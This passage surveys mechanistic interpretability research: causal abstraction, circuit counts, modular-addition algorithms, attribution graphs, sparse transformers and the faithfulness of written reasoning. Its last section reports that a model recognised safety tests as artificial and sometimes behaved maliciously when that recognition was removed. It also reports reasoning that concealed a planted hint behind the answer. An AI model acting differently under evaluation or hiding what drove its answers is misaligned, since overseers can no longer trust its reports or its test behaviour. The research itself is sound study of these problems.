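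*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to predict how small transformers behave on artificial tasks. To illustrate, suppose that all the training sequences come from four coins, which land heads 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. A model could learn to identify which of these coins is being tossed, or to estimate the bias of any coin. Suppose a new coin then lands heads ten times in a row. A predictor limited to the four coins gives heads a probability of 79% on the next toss, and it can never go above 80%. A predictor that starts with every bias equally likely gives $\tfrac{10+1}{10+2}$, or about 92%.

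According to Wurgaft and colleagues, a transformer's answers are a weighted mixture of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. The balance depends on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is. With only four coins to learn, memorising is simple, and the model soon does it. With thousands, a general method is simpler, so the model first learns to generalise. After enough training, the better fit from memorising can outweigh its added complexity, and the model shifts towards it. The account matched the transformers' predictions very closely throughout training, without using their internal weights. It also predicted that the shift to memorising takes disproportionately longer as the number of training tasks increases, and the researchers' experiments confirmed this.

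The two explanations support different predictions:

| Change | Induction heads | Near-optimal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher removes the head that finds "Quill" | The model gets worse at repeating new names | No prediction |
| Developers train on more varied tasks | No prediction | The model generalises more to new tasks, and for longer |
| Developers continue training for much longer | No prediction | The model may go back to memorised tasks |
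| A coin behaves like none in training | No prediction without further details of the network | 79% or 92%, depending on the training |

Both accounts are needed, because several different circuits could produce the same near-optimal predictions, and a model that memorises its tasks could use the same circuit as one that does not. Within the artificial tasks, the near-optimal account has wider scope, since it covers many transformers at every stage of their training. But researchers can calculate the best predictions for these tasks only because they designed them, and nobody can do the same for Internet text.

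Large models also depart from optimal prediction. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 estimates the probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't, the two do not reliably add up to 1, as an ideal reasoner's would. They suggest that such departures are a good guide to which behaviours need an explanation at another level. On this approach, researchers use the training task to work out what a well-adapted model would do, and they look inside the real model when it does something else.

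How much a why-explanation helps also depends on what someone wants to change. A developer worried that a model will fall back on memorised tasks can use a why-explanation to decide how varied the training data should be and when to stop training. But if a finished model keeps repeating phone numbers from earlier in the prompt, knowing which attention heads copy them would help the developer more.

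## When a network counts as carrying out a particular algorithm

Several of the five views rely on claims about which algorithm a network carries out. Some people think language models add with a general procedure, and others think they add with heuristics. To settle the disagreement, they need a test that both sides accept and that checks more than whether the answers match. Before language models existed, philosophers were already arguing about what such a test should require, and part of their dispute was about whether a rock could run a computer program.

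### A stone that adds

In 1967, Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if we can match its states to the computation's states so that they occur in the right order. Putnam himself (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) argued that this condition is far too easy to meet.

Suppose a stone warms in the sun for three minutes. We can label its state in the first minute "the inputs are 1, 2 and 3", in the second "1 + 2 is 3", and in the third "the answer is 6". The states occur in the right order, so if labels and order are enough, the stone has added three numbers. With other labels, it would have carried out a different computation. If almost anything carries out almost any computation, we explain nothing by saying that a brain or a network carries out a particular one.

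The standard reply is that the labels must also correctly describe what causes what and what would have happened in other cases. If the inputs had been 4, 5 and 6, the algorithm would have stored 9 in its second step, but nothing about the stone determines what its second state would then have been. David Chalmers added in 1996 that each component of the computation must correspond to its own part of the system, and that these parts must affect one another as the components do. One part of the stone would have to hold the sum of the first two numbers and another the third, and changing either part would have to change the answer.

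Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this reply precise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by using causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple model match corresponding interventions on a complex one.

### Swapping a stored sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it does so in two steps:

$$S = a + b, \qquad \text{answer} = S + c$$

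The researcher has also found a state that seems to hold $S$, and can test the idea as follows:

1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record that state. According to the algorithm, it holds 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the state with the recorded one.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's. The third number is still 3, so the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12 instead of the usual 6.

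This is an interchange intervention, a swap that gives part of the network the value it would have on another input. An answer of 12 supports the researcher's idea but does not establish it. A network that first stored $b + c$ would also answer 12 after a swap of that state, because 1 + (5 + 6) is 12. A swap from a run on 4, 5 and 7 would tell the two apart:

| What the swapped state holds | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 7 |
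|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 12 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 13 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 16 |
| $a$ alone | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

A wrong answer shows that this state doesn't hold $S$ or that the network doesn't use it in this way. The network might still carry out the algorithm with $S$ stored elsewhere, or it might keep a second copy of $S$, so that changing one copy could leave the answer at 6. To conclude that the network doesn't carry out the algorithm, the researcher would have to check every place where $S$ could be and every acceptable way of reading it.

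In symbols, the general requirement is

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The mapping $\tau$ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation means that intervening on the network and translating the outcome gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm and running it.

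### Variables that no neuron holds

In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons. Trained networks usually mix variables together. Suppose that two neurons hold

$$n_1 = S + 2c, \qquad n_2 = 2S - c$$

and that the next layer computes the answer as $(3n_1 + n_2)/5$. For 1, 2 and 3 the neurons hold 9 and 3, and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 6 they hold 21 and 12, and the answer is 15. Swapping only the first neuron gives 13.2, swapping only the second gives 7.8, and swapping both gives 15, so no swap of whole neurons gives 12.

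But the researcher can recover $S$ as $(n_1 + 2n_2)/5$ and $c$ as $(2n_1 - n_2)/5$. If the researcher changes $S$ from 3 to 9, keeps $c$ at 3 and translates back, both neurons take the value 15 and the network outputs 12. This translation is linear, meaning that each recovered quantity is a weighted sum of activations.

Geiger and colleagues describe a real network that had to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. Psychologists have given the same task to infants and chimpanzees. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find sets of neurons that held the result for each pair, but they found the results after rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer.

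On Geiger and colleagues' definition, a network implements an algorithm if some permitted translation of the network passes the test, so the result depends heavily on which translations we permit. Suppose another network computes $a + b + c$ in a single step, and also computes $a + b$ but never uses it. Changing the unused sum leaves the answer at 6. However, we could define "setting $S$ to 9" as changing the unused sum to 9 and rewriting the step for the total to compute $9 + c$. The network would then answer 12, as the algorithm requires. Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit of this kind, and acknowledge that many people would deny that it really carries out the algorithm.

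### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A network can pass such tests for several algorithms at once, even without elaborate translations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

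The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and", that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that passed the swap test. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 alignments with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. Davies replied to Quine that experiments can distinguish between rules that fit the same answers, but these experiments did not distinguish between the two algorithms.

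The figures depend on how Méloux and colleagues set up the problem. They studied small networks that compute logical functions and allowed only variables with two values. They also counted the same algorithm placed in different neurons as incompatible explanations, so the totals are not counts of different algorithms. XOR has only four possible pairs of inputs (apart from some random noise), so even a complete set of swaps rules out relatively few explanations.

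It is hard to say what these findings imply for language models, which have far more neurons than the networks studied but also do far more tasks. Enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. But training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions.

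Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simple explanations would solve the problem, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also consider whether having several explanations matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept any explanation that works, but explanations that match on four pairs of inputs could differ on untested ones.

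### Allowing any mapping at all

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If researchers may use any reversible mapping between a layer's activations and the algorithm's variables, however complicated, then every network that meets five assumptions passes the test for every algorithm that solves the same task. The assumptions are:

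- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps to occur in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

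The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. If a layer keeps all the information about the input, a complicated enough mapping can identify which run each set of activations came from. If the layer can also produce every output, the mapping can turn each swap into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. So even a network that had memorised every sum could pass the test for the two-step algorithm. The theorem covers only swaps that use values from actual runs, which are the kind researchers normally make.

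The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues argue that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. They admit that the third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including models that could not do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights on the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the first or the second person named in the sentence was the giver. With a small neural network as the mapping, the swap score reached 100% even for models with random weights. Such models have learned nothing, so the mapping must have supplied the ability to choose the name.

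Linear mappings gave more sensible results. For the largest model, the score rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss variables that the network stores in another way, but the test excludes nothing if they allow any mapping. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that anyone has found stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although others have found such storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues, however, count the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers as evidence of non-linear storage. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because a linear mapping can pick out the plane that contains a circle, but no single weighted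 sum gives the position on the circle.

### Does the mapping work on new cases?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their permissive definition. They argue that even a strange mapping gives control over the network, at least in principle, because it identifies an operation on the network for every change to the algorithm. But they deny that such a mapping always gives a good explanation. Besides explaining a system's answers to a fixed list of inputs, we usually want to predict what it will do with new inputs or after further training.

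For the network that adds three numbers, a researcher could find the mapping with numbers up to 50 and test it with numbers from 51 to 99. If swaps still had the predicted effects, the mapping would probably correspond to the network's own way of storing $S$. A mapping that had only memorised the right response to each swap would fail this test. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found with linear mappings to help predict whether a model would do well on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the altered version could give the price in another currency.

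The strictness of this test depends on which cases count as new. Sutter and colleagues got their score of 100% for random models on sentences not used to train the mapping. The mapping failed only when the new sentences also contained new names. A test on new examples of the same kind is therefore too weak to rule out an empty claim.

The proposal also leaves open what "implement" should mean. Under the permissive definition, a network that has memorised sums and meets the five assumptions implements the two-step algorithm, so saying that it does is true but explains little. People who find this absurd could restrict the definition, for example by allowing only linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues reply that if explaining a system just means knowing how interventions would change it, nothing justifies the restriction. In practice, both sides would drop the claim about the two-step algorithm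 once the mapping failed on new numbers.

Real networks also make mistakes. Suppose a network adds correctly except that it answers 14 for 2, 4 and 7. Strictly, it implements a version of addition with that exception built in. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, though it is less accurate. It may predict better, and it lets us say that the network has made an error. GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so researchers would have to decide how many exceptions they can tolerate and still describe what it does as addition.

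### Two ways to add around a circle

Modular addition is a well-studied example of a function that networks can compute by different procedures. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention learned to add by turning around a circle, a method that Nanda and colleagues had found earlier and that the paper calls the clock. The other, whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight, learned a method the paper calls the pizza.

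The difference is easiest to see on a clock face. To add 2 and 4, the clock method starts at 2 and moves 4 numbers clockwise. The pizza method takes the midpoint of the straight line between 2 and 4, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 on a clock, but their midpoint lies on the opposite side, towards 9. All pairs that add up to 6 have their midpoints on the line from 3 to 9, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer by finding which line the midpoint is nearest to, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls into.

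This method has a weakness. The midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line, so the network cannot tell 12 + 6 from 1 + 7. The scores of the two methods for a possible answer $c$ differ accordingly:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

On the clock face, $w$ is 30°. The clock method always gives the right answer a score of 1, but the pizza method gives it 1 for 3 + 3, 0.87 for 2 + 4, 0.5 for 1 + 5 and 0 for 12 + 6.

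The network with fixed attention showed this pattern. Its scores for the right answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network was right only 33% of the time with that one circle but 91% of the time with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

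The networks also responded differently to small changes in the vectors for the two numbers. In the pizza network, a change to the first vector had almost the same effect as the same change to the second, as we would expect if the network averages the two vectors. In the clock network, the two effects differed because the clock method multiplies the vectors' coordinates.

### One algorithm or two?

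McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to a standard method for searching a set of connected points, which checks all of a point's neighbours before going further. Programmers can store the points still to be checked in different ways without changing the search method.

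Their abstract algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 and know that it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. It must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number is 10, because no other number is in both lists.

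This exact method needs a modulus that is a product of smaller numbers, as 91 is, and does not work for a prime such as 59 or 113. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate groups instead. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, 7 and 15 almost coincide on the circle with frequency 14, so they fall in the same group there. Other circles separate them, and only the right answer is in the selected group on every circle. McCracken and colleagues assume that each neuron's response follows a wave with a single frequency, which they checked in many networks. Their argument implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments agreed.

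The clock and the pizza could both fit this description and still be different algorithms at a more detailed level. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later rejected that compromise in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They group all the neurons that contribute to one representation and compare the shapes these groups form across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that networks with fixed and trainable attention use equivalent representations and implement the same algorithm. Anyone who accepts this conclusion still has to explain why the distance between the two numbers affected the scores much more in one of Zhong and colleagues' networks than in the other.

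### The network and the explainer's purpose

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption, which researchers often make, that a network has one correct breakdown into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. An account of a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a single event, but the firing can itself be explained by channels in the cell's membrane. Williams and colleagues say that the most important level depends largely on what researchers want to do, such as control a model's outputs or detect deception. They use the same point to defend mechanistic interpretability against Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that it is reductionist.

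A sparse autoencoder's units are finer or coarser depending on the researchers' settings. This is a problem if researchers are looking for the network's true units, but it matters less if they can choose the units that best support prediction and intervention.

The clock and pizza algorithms fit this view well. A researcher needs to know which one a network uses in order to predict which sums it will get wrong after losing two of its circles. But the researcher can ignore the difference and use McCracken and colleagues' account to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus.

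But a researcher's purpose affects only which question to ask. Once the researcher has chosen an algorithm, a set of permitted mappings and a range of inputs, whether the swaps have the predicted effects depends only on the network. We also can't reconcile rival claims at the same level of detail by appealing to purposes. After a swap from 4, 5 and 7, the network outputs 12 if the state holds $a + b$ and 13 if it holds $b + c$, whatever the researcher wants to know. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, so we can't dismiss their conflicting explanations as views of one network from different levels.

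### Are these explanations causal?

All these tests treat a network as a system of causes. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that this is, strictly speaking, a mistake, for two reasons. Machine learning systems approximate mathematical functions, and we want to understand how those functions behave. These systems are also software, which many philosophers regard as abstract because the same program can run on many machines and we can say that a particular machine ran it wrongly. On this view, the causes are in the chips that run a program, not in the program itself.

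Buijsman wants researchers to keep using interventions. We can still say that the output would have been different if an input or an internal value had been different, as mathematicians sometimes do when they explain a result. But mathematical relations work in both directions. If 1 + 2 + $c$ = 6, we can work out the answer from $c$ or $c$ from the answer, yet we explain the answer by the inputs and not the other way round. Buijsman uses software's order of execution to settle the direction of explanation. Earlier steps determine later ones, and causal links connect them when a computer runs the program.

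The best reply also relies on that solution. If explanations get their direction from what happens when the program runs, causes still have a role in them. A how-explanation also has to describe more than the function. The clock and pizza algorithms compute the same function, so we can only tell them apart by their intermediate steps. Geiger and colleagues' framework allows for this because it compares two abstract models that each specify what depends on what. A claim about a physical system then requires a suitable causal model of that system.

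The dispute makes little difference to most interpretability research, because swapping $S$ has the same predicted result whether we call the dependence causal or mathematical. It matters when the hardware fails. If a damaged chip makes the network answer 13 instead of 12, the explanation has to include a physical cause outside the abstract program.

Buijsman's view is most convincing for explanations that do not describe the steps of a run. For example, a theorem shows that a risk-estimation system usually cannot satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once if the groups it compares have different underlying rates. This explains why developers must keep trading one kind of fairness against another, whatever algorithm their system uses.

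## How much of the behaviour of large models has been explained

Each how-explanation so far covers a narrow task, so researchers could agree on what it takes to carry out an algorithm and still understand little of a large model. The indirect-object circuit doesn't explain how GPT-2 small picks a verb, let alone how a chatbot writes a poem or refuses a request. Nobody has a list of everything a large model does, so nobody can say what percentage of it researchers have explained. But they can measure how well an explanation fits one task and report how often their methods produce an explanation at all.

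### What a good average can hide

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by its faithfulness (how closely its outputs match the full model's), its completeness (whether it contains everything the model uses for the task) and its minimality (whether it needs all of its parts). A fourth measure, generality, is whether the same account holds for other prompts and models.

No single measure is enough to judge an explanation. For example, the whole model would count as a perfectly faithful and complete circuit, but identifying it as the circuit would not explain how the model produces its behaviour.

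Faithfulness scores are usually averages. One version that Shi and colleagues give is the average gap between the model's score $s(M(x))$ and the circuit's score $s(C(x))$ over the task's inputs $x$:

$$F = \text{average of } |s(M(x)) - s(C(x))|$$

A perfect circuit gets 0. The 87% for the indirect-object circuit came from a different calculation, which divides the circuit's average score by the model's. The two can disagree sharply. In this invented example, each score is the preference for the right answer over the wrong one:

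| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 1.6 |

Dividing the averages gives a score of 100%, although the circuit doesn't match the model on any prompt and ranks the wrong answer higher on the last one. The average gap is a better measure here, but it can be small even when the circuit is badly wrong on one prompt. A circuit that matches the model exactly on 99 prompts and is off by 10 on the hundredth has an average gap of only 0.1. That one error is a serious flaw if the model does something dangerous on the hundredth prompt.

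### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi and colleagues ran their three strict tests on six circuits, four of which researchers had discovered in trained models. A circuit passed the equivalence test if it outscored the full model on 40–60% of the inputs. The independence test checked whether the rest of the model had lost all information about the task. A circuit passed the minimality test if removing any of its own connections mattered more than removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

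| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence (toy model) | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming variables in Python documentation (toy model) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |

In the "later year" task, the model has to continue openings such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. About half the connections in the circuit for this task turned out to be unnecessary, as did about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit.

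A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model but not by how much, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Shi and colleagues also did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

A more lenient test compared circuits with random sets of connections. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random sets containing 90% of the model's connections. The discovered circuits that passed any of the strict tests came from toy models, which suggests that explanations get worse as models grow, but four circuits are too few to establish this.

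### Attribution graphs

To find a circuit of this kind, researchers first have to choose a task and write many similar prompts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that can start from any single prompt. It is the method behind the study of 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it has four steps:

1. Train a set of features to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the vector at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both errors and the use of many features at once.
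2. Put the features in place of the MLPs. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For the prompt in question, add a correction wherever the features get an MLP's output wrong, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and discard those with little influence. What remains is an attribution graph.

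If an MLP's output is 10 and the features produce 7, the correction adds the missing 3. The corrected model therefore gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is not evidence that the two work in the same way. The graph represents the 3 as an "error node", which affects later steps but is itself unexplained.

The reconstruction error was about 22% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 12% for a smaller model with 18 layers. Without corrections for this error, the smaller model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so it does not measure how much of the model's ordinary behaviour the features reproduce.

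Error nodes matter most on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. Hendrycks and Hiscott had feared that explanations would fail in cases like this, where people most want them.

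Treating attention patterns as fixed leaves another gap. When asked which year the Second World War ended, Claude chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features marking the letter B, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that depended on which parts of the text the model attended to. The researchers found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

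A graph also covers only one prompt. The researchers looked for a single feature that makes Claude write "during" in twelve prompts that it completes with that word, but no feature was active on all twelve. An explanation based on a "during" feature from one prompt may therefore fail on another, and researchers have to group related features by hand.

Interventions on the model moderately supported the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the earlier feature from the model. The graphs predicted effects a few layers later reasonably well, but were much worse at predicting effects many layers later.

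Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. This is the closest thing to a coverage figure for a commercial model, but it does not mean that they have explained a quarter of Claude's behaviour, since they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Researchers can train a model to be easier to understand, instead of trying to interpret a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

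In an ordinary, or dense, model, each neuron is connected to every number in its input vector, so training can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for many concepts. A neuron with only a few connections can't take part in as many computations. Training therefore tends to keep each concept in a few places, and each task involves fewer parts of the model.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that were equally good at predicting code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that did well enough with the rest of the model held at its average activations. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

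The circuit for closing quoted text has only nine connections. An early MLP computes one number that is high for any quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the text, where the second number determines which mark the model writes.

Studying the circuit that a model uses to close Python lists led to the prediction of an error that testers might not have thought to look for. A flat list ends with one bracket, while a list inside a list ends with two. The model estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. Among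 40 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.05, so the explanation predicts that the model will write only one. The model did make this mistake on long lists. The researchers could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting extra open brackets in a comment before the list.

Sparse models, whose circuits are easier to understand, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and explained each by hand in about a day.

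There is limited evidence that these circuits resemble those in ordinary, dense models. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they average over the text too, though a different procedure could fail in the same way. In a more direct test, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. They changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and applied the translated change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, and two successes on small models do not establish that the dense model's whole procedure matches the sparse model's.

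*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of the individual weights in sparse models have explanations, but that the same is not true of dense models. Even if researchers find that a sparse and a dense model share a procedure, they may therefore be unable to read it from the dense model's weights.

### Words that a model is ready to produce

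Newer work on large models looks for intermediate results instead of complete circuits. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable ones. They measured how a small change to the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final vector at the same or a later position, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

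$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies a vector by the matrix $J_\ell$ and converts the result into token scores, which gives a list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

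The components that the lens identifies account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but this figure understates how much they explain. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues used another method to find a vector for the unspoken concept, then split it into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part made up only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the part of the activations that the lens can read.

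Other behaviour does not depend on these components. When the model was reading a Spanish passage, replacing the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked about a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. Removing the strongest of these components reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero at the highest setting, but barely affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Anthropic says in its summary that these components are not involved in most of what a language model does, including using correct grammar. A how-explanation of why the model writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" would probably have to describe other parts of the model.

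Even where the lens works well, it shows intermediate results and not the operations that connect them. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. This is good evidence about the order of the steps, but the model could get from 4 and 17 to 21 by rotating representations of the numbers around circles or by combining heuristics.

### Written reasoning

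The steps that reasoning models write out are part of the computation, and readers also treat them as a report of what determined the answer. They can be a poor report even when the computation depends on them, so reading them may not explain how the model reached its answer.

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of the first role. Removing the components that the lens reads harmed Sonnet 4.5's answers to school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

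Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a particular written step by changing that step. Suppose a model computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by writing 21, then 42, then 49. If researchers replace 21 with 22 and let the model continue, it should write 44 and then 51 if it relies on the text. If it still ends with 49, it may have computed the answer internally, or detected the error and corrected it.

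In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's explanation of its output is just another output, produced by predicting tokens and not by examining the process that led to the first answer. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" and holds that they cannot reflect that process if the model has no access to information about it. The argument also applies when the model gives the answer and the explanation in a single reply. Sarkar also cites studies in which models systematically misrepresented the real reason for their predictions.

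The weak point in this argument is the assumption about access. Attention lets a model draw on activations from earlier in the text, so it has some information about its earlier processing. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model can report such information. They told it that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, added the component for a concept such as "lightning" while it read the message, and started its reply for it with a claim to have detected a thought. The model named the right concept in most trials, so a model's reports can sometimes depend on its internal states. But naming one planted concept is much easier than describing a procedure, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was mostly wrong.

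A model can also do computation that does not appear in the text it is writing. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in the middle of the copied sentence, which contained no trace of the sum. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test as artificial. When the researchers removed the components corresponding to these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before, so the components had affected its behaviour, whether or not its output mentioned that the test was artificial.

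An omission like this can occur even when every written step affects the answer. Suppose researchers add "A professor thinks the answer is B" to a question, and the model switches from A to B. It writes a plausible argument for B without mentioning the professor. Changing that argument might well change the answer, so the text is part of the computation. But the added sentence determined which argument the model wrote. Researchers have to vary the question as well as the reasoning to detect this influence.

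*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it is still unclear whether models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning they give. This probably varies from case to case. Written reasoning counts as a how-explanation of an answer if changing the steps changes the answer in the way their content implies, and if no unmentioned factor had a large influence on the steps or the answer. Even then, it explains the procedure only at the level of the text. That may be enough for a teacher checking a calculation, but a developer who wants to know why the model wrote 21 after "4 + 17" still has to look inside the network.
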